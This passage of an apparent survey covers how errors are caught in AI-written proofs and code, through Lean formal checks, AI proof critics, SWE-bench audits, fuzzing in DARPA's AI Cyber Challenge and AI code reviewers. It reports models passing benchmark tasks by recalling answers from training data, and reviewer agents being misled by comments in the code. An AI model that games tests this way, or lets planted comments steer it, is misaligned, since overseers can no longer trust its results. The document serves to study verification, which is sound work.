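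According to the repository, about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that the company had released about half of the results without full verification. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but by either one, people or AI critics must check a large part of the release by reading ordinary prose.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. This is a poor estimate of the share with flaws, because some revisions only clarified the text and nobody could have read most of the manuscripts carefully in a day. Infobae was still reporting three withdrawals on 29 November, a number it took from the October reports. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to turn out correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

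Even deciding which papers to read takes work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. When the article's writer asked ChatGPT about the release, its reply described one of the best-known results as "a serious hallucination". The article doesn't name a specific flaw behind this verdict, so readers can't tell whether ChatGPT found a real one.

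Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. The company was more cautious later that month with a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI withheld the proof while a committee of five physicists checked whether it was correct. Withholding a proof spares other mathematicians from reading it if it is wrong, but leaves only a few people to look for errors.

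### What a Lean proof leaves to the reader

Lean has a small program, the kernel, that checks every inference in a formal proof. If the kernel accepts a proof, nobody needs to search it for an invalid step, however long it is. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to Liu, Alpöge released it as a Lean file, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. No person could read that many lines, but a reader who trusts the kernel only has to check the statement being proved and the assumptions behind it.

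noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, lists three things to check. The file may add an axiom of its own, which amounts to assuming something without proof. It may contain the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing argument, so that everything built on the gap appears to go through. A program can detect both of these. But someone also has to decide whether the statement in Lean means the same as the theorem in the paper.

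For example, the faulty derivation of 42 claimed that the sum of the first *n* even numbers is *n*² + 6. Lean would reject any proof that this holds for every *n*. But if whoever wrote the Lean version put "for some *n*" instead, Lean would accept a proof that used *n* = 6, where the formula is right. The paper's claim would still be false.

Careful people often make mistakes in this translation. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team wrote Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers from one of the top mathematics journals. The work took ten months and covered only the statements, not their proofs. After reviewing every statement by hand, the team ran three AI audits on each, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol.

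The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 Lean statements. They also found that in another seven papers, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption and was false as written. Most of these omissions were trivial. For instance, one theorem's upper bound on a positive quantity includes the logarithm of a number that the paper doesn't require to be at least 2. If that number is 1, its logarithm is zero, which makes the bound zero, and a positive quantity can't be at most zero.

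The auditing models had an easier job than most critics in earlier sections. They compared one short statement with another, and their instructions encouraged them to test special cases and try to prove or disprove them. The paper doesn't report how many of their objections the team rejected, so the audits' precision is unknown. Nobody has found another wrong statement since the August release. By 2 October, outside teams had submitted accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems. Without the audits, some of those proofs could have established the wrong theorem.

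A larger collection, Formal Conjectures, had 3,604 Lean statements by the same date and had already merged 511 fixes for wrong translations.

### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

Even if the Lean statement is right, Lean may have checked a different argument from the one in the paper. On 8 September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It concerns a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, and it came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's figures of about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

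A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean code did not match the written proof. Hansen told the Hindustan Times that the code probably solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. Liu also mentions a dispute about whether the formal statement captures the informal one.

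If Hansen is right, the theorem is probably true, but the written proof has had no formal check. If one of its lemmas were false, the Lean code would still run without errors, because the code never uses that lemma. A mathematician who borrowed the lemma for another paper would copy the mistake, much as two of the withdrawn manuscripts relied on a faulty construction. Anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or build on it therefore has to search it for errors as if the Lean code didn't exist.

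### An objection to a missing bar

A critic can also misread a sound proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released on 1 August, presented results that an early version of the company's Astra model had found on ten open problems. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean proof for each result. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 reviews of the ten chapters and found no confirmed error in any main result.

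One early review had reported what looked like a serious error. Chapter 6 concerns games that players win or lose, and asks what happens when they play *n* copies at once. At one point the proof uses a condition that amounts to this:

$$\frac{\text{sum of } P(\overline{W}_i \text{ given } W_D) \text{ over the copies } i \text{ outside } D}{\text{number of copies outside } D} > \delta$$

Here *W*ᵢ means that the players win copy *i*, *W*_D means that they win every copy in a set *D*, and the bar means "not". The condition is that, given that the players win every copy in *D*, the average chance of losing one of the other copies is more than *δ*. The reviewer objected that the condition was the wrong way round.

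The program that extracted the reviewer's text from the PDF had dropped the bar. Without it, the condition is about the chance of winning, not losing. If the chance of losing each remaining copy is 10% and *δ* is 20%, the real condition fails, but the altered one holds because the chance of winning is 90%. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and one could even build a counterexample to that formula. The reviewers withdrew the objection after they looked at the typeset page.

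More readings of the same extracted text might only have repeated the objection, and opening the original PDF took much less work. The result also had a Lean proof. This was a reason to doubt the objection, but not a decisive one, because the Lean proof might have used a different argument.

The reviews of Chapter 8 left more doubt. Two reviewers found no error, but one asked for major revisions because several passages of analysis were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as incompletely verified. The category is useful because a critic who can't follow a step has neither found a flaw nor shown that the step is sound. Three of the ten chapters had only one review each. The number of reviews also overstates how much was checked, because some reviewers accepted long calculations without redoing them.

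Later research gave a different kind of check on Chapter 7, which shows that a certain problem about grids of points is hard to approximate within a factor of *n*^(1/400). Another mathematician, Song, then published a proof that it is hard to approximate even within the much larger factor of about *n*^(1/8). If Song's theorem is right and uses the same definitions, it implies OpenAI's weaker conclusion even if the proof in Chapter 7 has a flaw.

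None of these checks would show whether the ideas were new. Scientific American reported that experts who read the paper found two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing them. Whether this counts as a flaw depends on what the check is for. It doesn't make a theorem false, but it does undermine OpenAI's claim that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade.

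### Checking the First Proof solutions

Testing critics on research mathematics requires proofs whose flaws experts have already identified. Many of these come from First Proof, a challenge that eleven mathematicians set in February 2026 using ten lemmas from their current research. In OpenAI's *first proof submissions*, a researcher recounts that a model still in training solved two of the problems over a weekend and later, by the company's estimate, at least three more. Liu reports that experts judged about five of the model's solutions correct. OpenAI thought another attempt was likely correct until experts and other readers criticised it.

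*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) used 21 AI-written proofs from this challenge, of which experts had found 11 sound and 10 flawed. Sun's method starts by having a model split the proof into small steps and try to write out each one in full, following the original reasoning, rather than by asking it for flaws. For each step, the model records what comes from earlier in the proof, what comes from outside sources, and what is routine.

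Each step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" only if the full version works and every outside theorem has a proof or a precise source. To mark a step "flawed", the model must identify a specific error, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem, and then reconsider whether the objection is a quibble. The method accepts a proof when every step is verified, and rejects it after confirming a flaw or making no progress in five attempts in a row.

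Sun compared this with three simpler approaches that used the same generation of OpenAI models. For a flawed proof, a critic got credit only if it also identified a wrong step. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Sound proofs passed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 7.67 | 8.33 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, whole proof, strict prompt | 8 | 7.33 |
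| Codex with GPT-5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's method | 10 | 8 |

The table doesn't support Sun's claim that the simpler approaches fail consistently. One of them, reading one sentence at a time, gave the right verdict on 18 of 21 proofs, the same as the full method. It accepted one more flawed proof than the full method did and one more sound proof, but with so few proofs these differences could easily be chance. The main evidence for the full method is a single flawed proof of problem 7, which all three simpler approaches accepted. The false mathematics in that proof looked rigorous and was unfamiliar to the model.

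Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that its training data included discussions of First Proof. This is plausible because the problems and expert comments are public, and the same concern applies to any model tested on them. Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned the challenge, but the model could still have recalled something without mentioning it.

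Two of the three sound proofs that Sun's method rejected, both for problem 10, divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated assumptions allow those entries to be zero, but specialists take it for granted that they are positive. The model flagged the possible division by zero, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. In the *Annals* audits, a missing assumption of this kind was a correct finding, because Lean requires every assumption to be stated. A critic's precision therefore depends partly on whether the proof is for specialists or for a computer.

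Demanding a source for every outside theorem can cause errors too. Liu describes a case in which Rethlas, an AI system that writes proofs and has a second model check them, needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. Its rules required it to quote each cited theorem in full, which would have meant copying the book's text. It cited a freely available survey instead, but the theorem it cited there leaves out the part the proof needed. The main result was still correct.

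### Proposing errors, then checking them

OSVerify, which Liu presents as one of a group of related tools by Liu and collaborators, splits the critic's work between two AI agents. The first breaks a proof into parts and proposes as many possible errors as it can. The second examines each proposed error separately and classes it as not real, minor or substantial. The first agent can raise false alarms because the second is meant to filter them out. The calibrator in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* serves a similar purpose.

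The developers wanted a strict checker partly for use inside systems that search for proofs. One of these, Danus, builds a proof out of small facts that a checking model has accepted. In one run, the checking model accepted 3,157 facts, and Danus used 499 of them to prove the main theorem. If each of those 499 independently had a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false would be 39%.

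The main test measures how many flawed proofs a method can reject while rejecting at most 5% of sound ones. All the methods below use GPT-OSS-120B, which is weaker than current frontier models.

| Method | Putnam proofs | *Hard2Verify* | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 readings | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second agent | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

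The zeros mean that a single reading could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting everything. OSVerify also did better than voting when both used the same number of tokens, so extra computation doesn't fully explain its advantage. But the sets contain only 50 sound proofs from the Putnam competition, 37 in *Hard2Verify* and 35 from First Proof, so the 5% limit allows two wrong rejections in the first set and one in each of the others. Adding a few difficult sound proofs could change the scores a lot.

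The second agent also helped other critics when the developers attached it to them. On *Hard2Verify*, under the condition that no correct proof could be rejected, the share of flawed proofs rejected rose from 0% to 92.6% for the pseudo-formalisation method and from 71.2% to 80.8% for a method based on debate between several models. This suggests that many critics already find the real errors but can't separate them from their false alarms.

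Liu also reports results on new research with stronger models. In one case, Liu and two colleagues had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong in an early draft. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error that affected three places and suggested fixes.

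A count of clean readings is weak evidence that a proof is correct unless one knows how often a single reading catches the kind of error it might contain. If each of the twelve readings had an independent 50% chance of catching the draft's error, all twelve would miss it only about once in 4,100 times. With an independent 10% chance each, they would all miss it 28% of the time. The error may have been hard to see, or the models may have tended to miss the same kinds of error.

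In another case, a mathematician had GPT-6 Pro draft a proof of a conjecture about two ways of constructing a basis. Codex reviewed the draft, and OSVerify then caught a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired it, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify caught a different one that again invalidated the proof.

Liu says that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on well-known problems, which Liu's notes attribute to the October release. According to Liu, experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after revision. The eleven weren't a random sample, and papers on famous problems may be longer or harder than the rest. If they had been random, the result would suggest that at least three-quarters of the 722 manuscripts contain such a mistake, compared with the 2.4% that OpenAI withdrew or revised in the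 first day.

OSVerify's developers produced all of these results and chose which cases to present. The case studies don't report how many false alarms an expert had to read before reaching each real error. Because OSVerify found a mistake in all eleven preprints, that test can't show whether it would also report mistakes in a sound paper. An independent team could find out by running it on a mixture of sound and flawed papers, without knowing which were which, and having specialists check every objection.

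In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times. An AI judge flagged errors in 29 of the 1,395 proofs. Two human experts reviewed every flagged proof and confirmed errors in 26, a precision of about 90%. Eleven of the 29 reports came from a separate check that looked only for contradictions in the geometry, such as points in inconsistent positions. The experts read only a sample of the proofs that the judge had passed, so the study is much better evidence about the judge's false alarms than about its misses.

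## Bugs in generated code: tests, analysis tools, fuzzing and model reviewers

Someone checking a program can run it as well as read it, which isn't possible with a proof in ordinary prose. Running the program makes some bugs very easy to find, but it is little help with others unless the person checking knows what the program should have done.

Suppose a user asks an AI model for a function that takes a room's bookings and returns the times when the room is in use. The specification says to merge bookings that overlap or touch, so 9–10 and 10–11 should become 9–11. The model writes this in Python:

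```python
def merge(bookings):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(bookings):
        if merged and start < merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The function sorts the bookings by start time and goes through them in order. If a booking starts before the last merged interval ends, the function extends that interval. Otherwise it starts a new one. The bug is the `<` in the fourth line, which should be `<=` because the function currently does not merge 9–10 with 10–11.

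### Four ways to look for the bug

Suppose the user has three tests: one with two overlapping bookings, one with a gap between two bookings, and one with no bookings. The function passes all three. Together the tests run every line of the function, so a coverage tool, which measures the share of the code that the tests run, would report 100%. A test with the bookings 9–10 and 10–11 would expose the bug, but only if someone thinks to write it.

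A static analyser examines code without running it and looks for patterns that are usually mistakes, such as using a variable before it has a value. It would report nothing here, because correct programs use both `<` and `<=` to compare times, and only the specification determines which is wrong.

Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, usually to see whether it crashes. This function doesn't crash on any valid list of bookings, so a fuzzer could try a billion lists and report nothing, even though many of the outputs would be wrong.

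The fuzzer lacks a suitable oracle, meaning a way to determine whether a program's behaviour is correct. In the user's three tests, the oracle is the expected output someone wrote down. Checking for crashes is a convenient oracle because hardly any program is supposed to crash, but it can't detect a wrong answer.

A general rule can also serve as an oracle, but only if the bug violates it. The buggy function satisfies the rule that the output must cover the same times as the input, because 9–10 and 10–11 cover the same times as 9–11. It also satisfies the rule that no two output intervals may overlap. It violates only the rule that no two output intervals may overlap or touch.

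With that last rule, the fuzzer just needs an input in which two bookings touch. Suppose it generates two bookings at random, each with a start and an end chosen from *N* possible times. There are $\binom{N}{2}$ possible bookings, and any three times give two ordered pairs of bookings that touch at the middle one. The chance of a touching pair is therefore

$$\frac{2\binom{N}{3}}{\binom{N}{2}^2}$$

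If bookings start and end on one of 24 whole hours, this is one input in 19. If they can use any of the 1,440 minutes in a day, it is about one in 1,080. A fuzzer that tries thousands of inputs a second would find the bug almost immediately in either case.

A model that checks the code against the specification might report that the specification says "overlap or touch" but the code's `<` leaves out bookings that only touch. It might also wrongly claim that the function fails when bookings arrive out of order, since the third line sorts them. If the specification had only said to merge overlapping bookings, nobody could tell whether the report about touching ones was right, because a calendar might deliberately show back-to-back meetings separately.

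### Tests that give the wrong verdict

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates additional test inputs for programming problems, partly with a language model and partly by altering existing inputs. The added inputs exposed many wrong programs that had passed the original tests in HumanEval, a popular set of short problems used to test AI models. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) reports that EvalPlus made HumanEval's tests 81 times as extensive and lowered models' pass rates by 13.6% to 15.3% on average.

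Tests can also fail correct programs. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks based on real problems in Python projects. A model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of these tasks, about 16% of the whole set.

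The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one description covered a single problem with a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three problems.

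Models sometimes passed these tests anyway, because they had seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, it recalled the project's later release notes, which named a parameter that the task didn't mention. Such a pass is weak evidence that the model could fix an unfamiliar bug.

The audit concentrated on tasks that a strong model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and to miss ones that were too lenient. A second audit, reported in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found both. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% to be. The engineers thought the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests covered too little and could pass an incomplete fix, compared with only 4.1% for the agents.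 OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

Another way to check the tests is to ask people who maintain the software. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have refused to merge about half of the passing changes, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. The adjustment matters because they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

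Some of these refusals were for untidy code, but the maintainers also found changes that didn't solve the problem or that broke something else. The models had only one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so METR doesn't claim that models can't write acceptable changes. Still, the tests missed many defects that were left for a reviewer to find. These changes were small, though, with the human-written solutions changing about 17 lines on average.

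The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes, across 27 tasks, that had failed the tests, and found a valid change for only one task. This need not conflict with the high rate of faulty tests in OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI chose the tasks most likely to have unfair tests.

### Fuzzing and AI models on the same planted bugs

DARPA, a US military research agency, tested combinations of fuzzing, program analysis and AI models in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching real C and Java software for security bugs without human help. Organisers had planted 63 bugs in the software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each team had up to $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for AI models.

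To get credit for a bug, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave in a way the organisers could reproduce, so a model's plausible but false report would earn nothing. This rule also excluded bugs that don't cause such misbehaviour. The booking function's error would not have counted, because the function runs normally and returns the wrong list.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted bugs (86%) and patched 43 (68%). It gives a cost of about $152 per task, which isn't the cost of finding one bug, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts a patch, a triggering input, a verdict on an alert, or a linked set of these as a separate success. The presentation puts total spending at about $359,000, or roughly $6,600 for each planted bug the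 teams found. That total also covers patches, the discovery of other bugs, and cases where several teams found the same bug.

To see what the AI systems added, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same planted bugs. They ran it three times, for up to six hours each, and counted a bug as found if any run triggered it. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 bugs in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Combining these results with DARPA's total gives:

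| | At least one team found the bug | No team found the bug |
|---|---|---|
| **The fuzzer found it** | 32 | 2 |
| **The fuzzer missed it** | 22 | 7 |

Some of the 22 bugs that only the teams found needed inputs a fuzzer would be unlikely to produce by chance, such as a PDF containing a particular kind of form. A model could read the code, work out the required format, and write a program to generate suitable files. Since nearly all the teams also used fuzzing, the table mostly shows what their systems could do beyond fuzzing, rather than how models compare with it. One team used only ordinary fuzzing and model-generated inputs and still found several bugs that the fuzzer had missed, which suggests that the models accounted for much of the teams' advantage.

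The fuzzer had some advantages over the teams. Zhang and colleagues ran it only on the parts of each program through which an input could reach a planted bug, while the teams had to decide where to spend their time. Several of the teams' systems also broke down during the final. But 15 of the 22 additional bugs were in challenges where the systems received a specific change to inspect rather than a whole program. As in the worked model, knowing where to look probably helped a lot.

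The two methods also depended on their crash detectors. Fuzzers often use sanitizers, tools that stop a program when it does something dangerous that might not otherwise crash it, such as reading outside its own memory. One planted bug, an arithmetic overflow, required a different sanitizer from the usual one, and only one team's system handled it.

### Fixes that stop the crash

A crash is much less useful for deciding whether a fix is right. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents the inputs that triggered the planted bugs and asked them to write patches. The researchers then checked that the patched program still built, that the input no longer triggered the bug, and that the program passed its functional tests.

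Human reviewers found that 20 of the 53 Claude Code fixes that passed these checks (38%) were wrong. They rejected 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%). Some patches for endless loops stopped the loop after a fixed number of repetitions, leaving the cause in place. Others changed what the program did in ways its tests didn't cover. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now old, so these rates may not apply to current models. The agents' model use cost about $341 in total, while manual review took two person-weeks.

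The final also tested, on a small scale, how well AI systems can judge static analysis alerts. Teams received 13 alerts in the format static analysers use, of which 8 were real and 5 were false. One team that mainly asked a model for a verdict got 10 right, and another got 9. Calling every alert real would have got 8 right, so neither result is impressive, though 13 alerts are too few to tell much.

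Three other teams relied mainly on finding a crash that matched the alert. Two of them made no mistakes in the answers they submitted, but one of those submitted only one answer. The third team wrongly matched crashes to two false alerts. A matching crash can confirm an alert, but failing to find one doesn't show that the alert is false, so these teams had no good way to reject the five false alerts.

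The systems have also found bugs that nobody planted. DARPA initially reported 18 from the final, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. According to Cybersecurity Dive, DARPA then paid finalists to search other important open-source software, and they had found 83 vulnerabilities there by the time the programme ended in March 2026.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

A model reviewer can report a bug without a crash or a failing test, but a developer then has to check whether the report is right. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that examines all of OpenAI's own pull requests. By October 2025 it was also handling over 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search an entire project and run code. In tests with GPT-5, these abilities helped it catch more of the serious bugs and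 raise fewer false alarms.

The team deliberately gave up some recall to improve precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want the expected benefit of a comment to exceed its cost:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} > C_{\text{verification}} + P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose it takes 10 minutes to check any comment, and a false alarm wastes another 5. If a correct report of a bug saves an hour, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 23% chance of being right. For a bug that would take 10 hours to deal with later, a 2.5% chance is enough. A comment that would save only 5 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certain to be correct.

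At OpenAI, developers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These figures don't measure precision, because a developer might make a harmless change to settle a false alarm or ignore a real bug. They don't measure recall either, because nobody knows how many bugs the reviewer missed.

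Trębacz and colleagues tested their AI reviewer's recall on bugs that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found many of the serious ones, even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But when the team reduced the reviewer's computation, recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. This may be because the reviewer and the coding agent are the same underlying model and share some misunderstandings, but the difference could also come from the kinds of bugs in the two sets. The team warns that developers may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

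### How many known bugs reviewers find

Other researchers have measured recall by tracing known bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Microsoft, gave AI agents 1,000 such pull requests from 98 public projects without telling them that there was a bug. An agent got credit if one of the five comments it ranked as most serious identified the known bug.

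The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older, had found 47.7%. Claude Opus 5 did better on bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged (79.6%) than on bugs that people discovered later (64.2%). The bugs that people had missed at first were harder for the model too, so it is less useful as a check after human review than the overall figure suggests.

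Recall was much lower in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), where the best systems found only about a third of 174 known bugs. The original reviewers had missed all of these bugs, and the models were older or smaller than Claude Opus 5. In the basic method, the models also read the change in a single call, without exploring the project. These differences could explain much of the gap, so the one-third figure doesn't describe what the best agents can do now.

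A commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1% of the bugs in the same test, although AI judges considered 78% of its comments useful. The judges counted suggestions about style or speed as useful, so a reviewer could score well while missing nearly every bug that mattered. Usefulness is also subjective. When three expert developers labelled 60 comments, their pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

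*OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports both recall and precision, including for its developers' own tool. That tool found 12% to 20% of the known issues, and 25% to 38% of its comments matched one. Two configurations of Claude Code found more of the known issues (23% to 29%), but only 7% to 8% of their comments matched one. As with planted flaws, some of the unmatched comments may have described real issues missing from the record.

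A code review can be scored by testing the code it leads to, instead of judging whether its comments match a human reviewer's. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Yang et al., 2026) turns human reviewers' comments into tests, then checks whether a second AI agent can use a review to write code that passes them. Tools including Claude Code and Codex identified about 40% of the issues. The tests give a pass-or-fail result, but it depends partly on the second agent, which might misunderstand a good comment or fix a bug that the comment described badly.

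### Larger changes and missing context

Yang and colleagues used a statistical model to consider many features of each task together, and found that model reviewers had lower recall on larger or more varied code changes. Recall was also lower when finding the bug required reasoning about code elsewhere in the project. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from a company's private software, where many of the bugs were impossible to infer from the change alone.

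*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a much steeper decline. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model tested, had an F1 of 0.847 on artificial examples and 0.066 on real pull requests, which were about 20 times as long. Haiku did best on changes of 10 to 50 lines, and the paper calls size the main predictor of performance. But it combined artificial and real examples when comparing sizes, and the real ones also had more formatting changes and interactions between files, so it's unclear how much of the decline was due to length.

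More computation helps, but some ways of using it are much more efficient than others. In Yang and colleagues' tests, prompts that encouraged an agent to explore the project improved performance by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. Using several agents improved it by 4.7% but cost over five times as much. Even Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns and spent most of the rest reading and searching. Some agents also believed misleading comments in the code. If the model that wrote the booking function had added "touching bookings stay separate by design", a reviewer might have accepted the comment without checking the specification.

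The other methods have different difficulties with long programs. Running a test usually takes little compute, but the number of possible paths through the code can grow very quickly. A program with 10 independent yes-or-no conditions has up to 1,024 paths, and one with 20 can have over a million. A static analyser can examine each function separately in roughly constant time per line, but following values between functions takes longer, and the analyser has more chances to raise false alarms in a long program.

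Building a large program for fuzzing can take a long time. Wireshark, one of the programs in the AI Cyber Challenge, had 4.9 million lines of code and 47 entry points for fuzzing. Building a version of it took most of the 30 minutes that the winning team's system allowed for one patch, so the system ran out of time on a bug that one of its agents could fix in lab tests.

### What a clean result proves

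A clean result means something different for each method:

| Method | What it needs | Flaws it can find | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Code that runs, and expected outputs | Wrong behaviour on the chosen inputs | The program gave the expected outputs on those inputs |
| Static analysis | The code and a set of rules | Violations of those rules | The tool found no violations; some tools can prove there are none of a certain kind |
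| Fuzzing | Code that runs, and a crash detector or other oracle | Failures the oracle recognises, on inputs the fuzzer reaches | No input it tried caused such a failure |
| Model review | The code, and preferably the specification and the rest of the project | Potentially any kind, including omissions | Depends on the model's recall for similar bugs |

For a model reviewer, the last entry can make a large difference. Suppose 20% of changes contain a bug, and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. If its recall is 64%, a change that it passes has about an 8% chance of containing a bug. If its recall is 8%, the chance is nearly 19%, barely lower than the 20% before the review.

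Combining the methods can make up for some of their weaknesses. A model can read the specification for the booking function and write the rule that no two intervals in the output may touch, and a fuzzer can then apply the rule to thousands of inputs. Running the function on an unsorted list would also show that the model's objection about sorting is false. Several teams in the AI Cyber Challenge similarly combined models and fuzzers, using a crash to confirm a possible bug that the model had flagged.

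This works only if the rule is right. If one model writes both the function and the rule, and misreads the specification to mean that touching bookings should stay separate, the fuzzer will accept the wrong output every time.

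## Security bug reports and the cost of false alarms

A company that runs its own code reviewer can adjust it or switch it off if it raises too many false alarms. The maintainers of an open-source program have less control, because anyone can report a security bug to them and they have to read each report in case it is real. Since most of the code is sound, even a fairly accurate critic will produce mostly false alarms.

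Suppose a critic reads 1,000 functions, 10 of which contain a security bug. It has 80% recall and wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions. It reports 8 real bugs and about 50 false ones, so only about 14% of its reports are right. In general, if *π* is the share of functions with a bug, *r* is the critic's recall and *f* is its false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

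| Flawed functions per 1,000 | Real bugs reported | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 50 | 1.6% |

The critic is equally good in every row. As a project fixes its bugs, it moves down the table and the critic becomes less useful to it. If the maintainers fix the 8 bugs and someone else runs an equally good critic on the code, about 3% of the new reports will be right.

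The person who runs the critic may spend very little, but the maintainers have to sort through its reports. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program that transfers data over networks and runs in phones, cars and most other connected devices. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he estimates that each security report occupies three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. At those rates, sorting the critic's 58 or so reports would take at least 86 hours, or about 11 hours for each real bug. Some members of curl's security team may have only three hours a week for the project.

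### Running o3 on the Linux kernel

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan described in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* a test of OpenAI's o3 model on ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had already found a use-after-free bug there by hand. In this type of bug, a program keeps using memory after releasing it, sometimes after an attacker has changed its contents. When someone logged in again on a valid session, ksmbd released the record of the session's user but could still use it before a new one replaced it.

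Heelan wanted to know how o3 would do as part of an automated tool, so he chose the code by a rule that such a tool could follow. He included the code that handles the login command, the functions it calls up to three levels deep, and the code that manages connections. This came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens. He told o3 to look for use-after-free bugs and to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm, then ran the same request 100 times.

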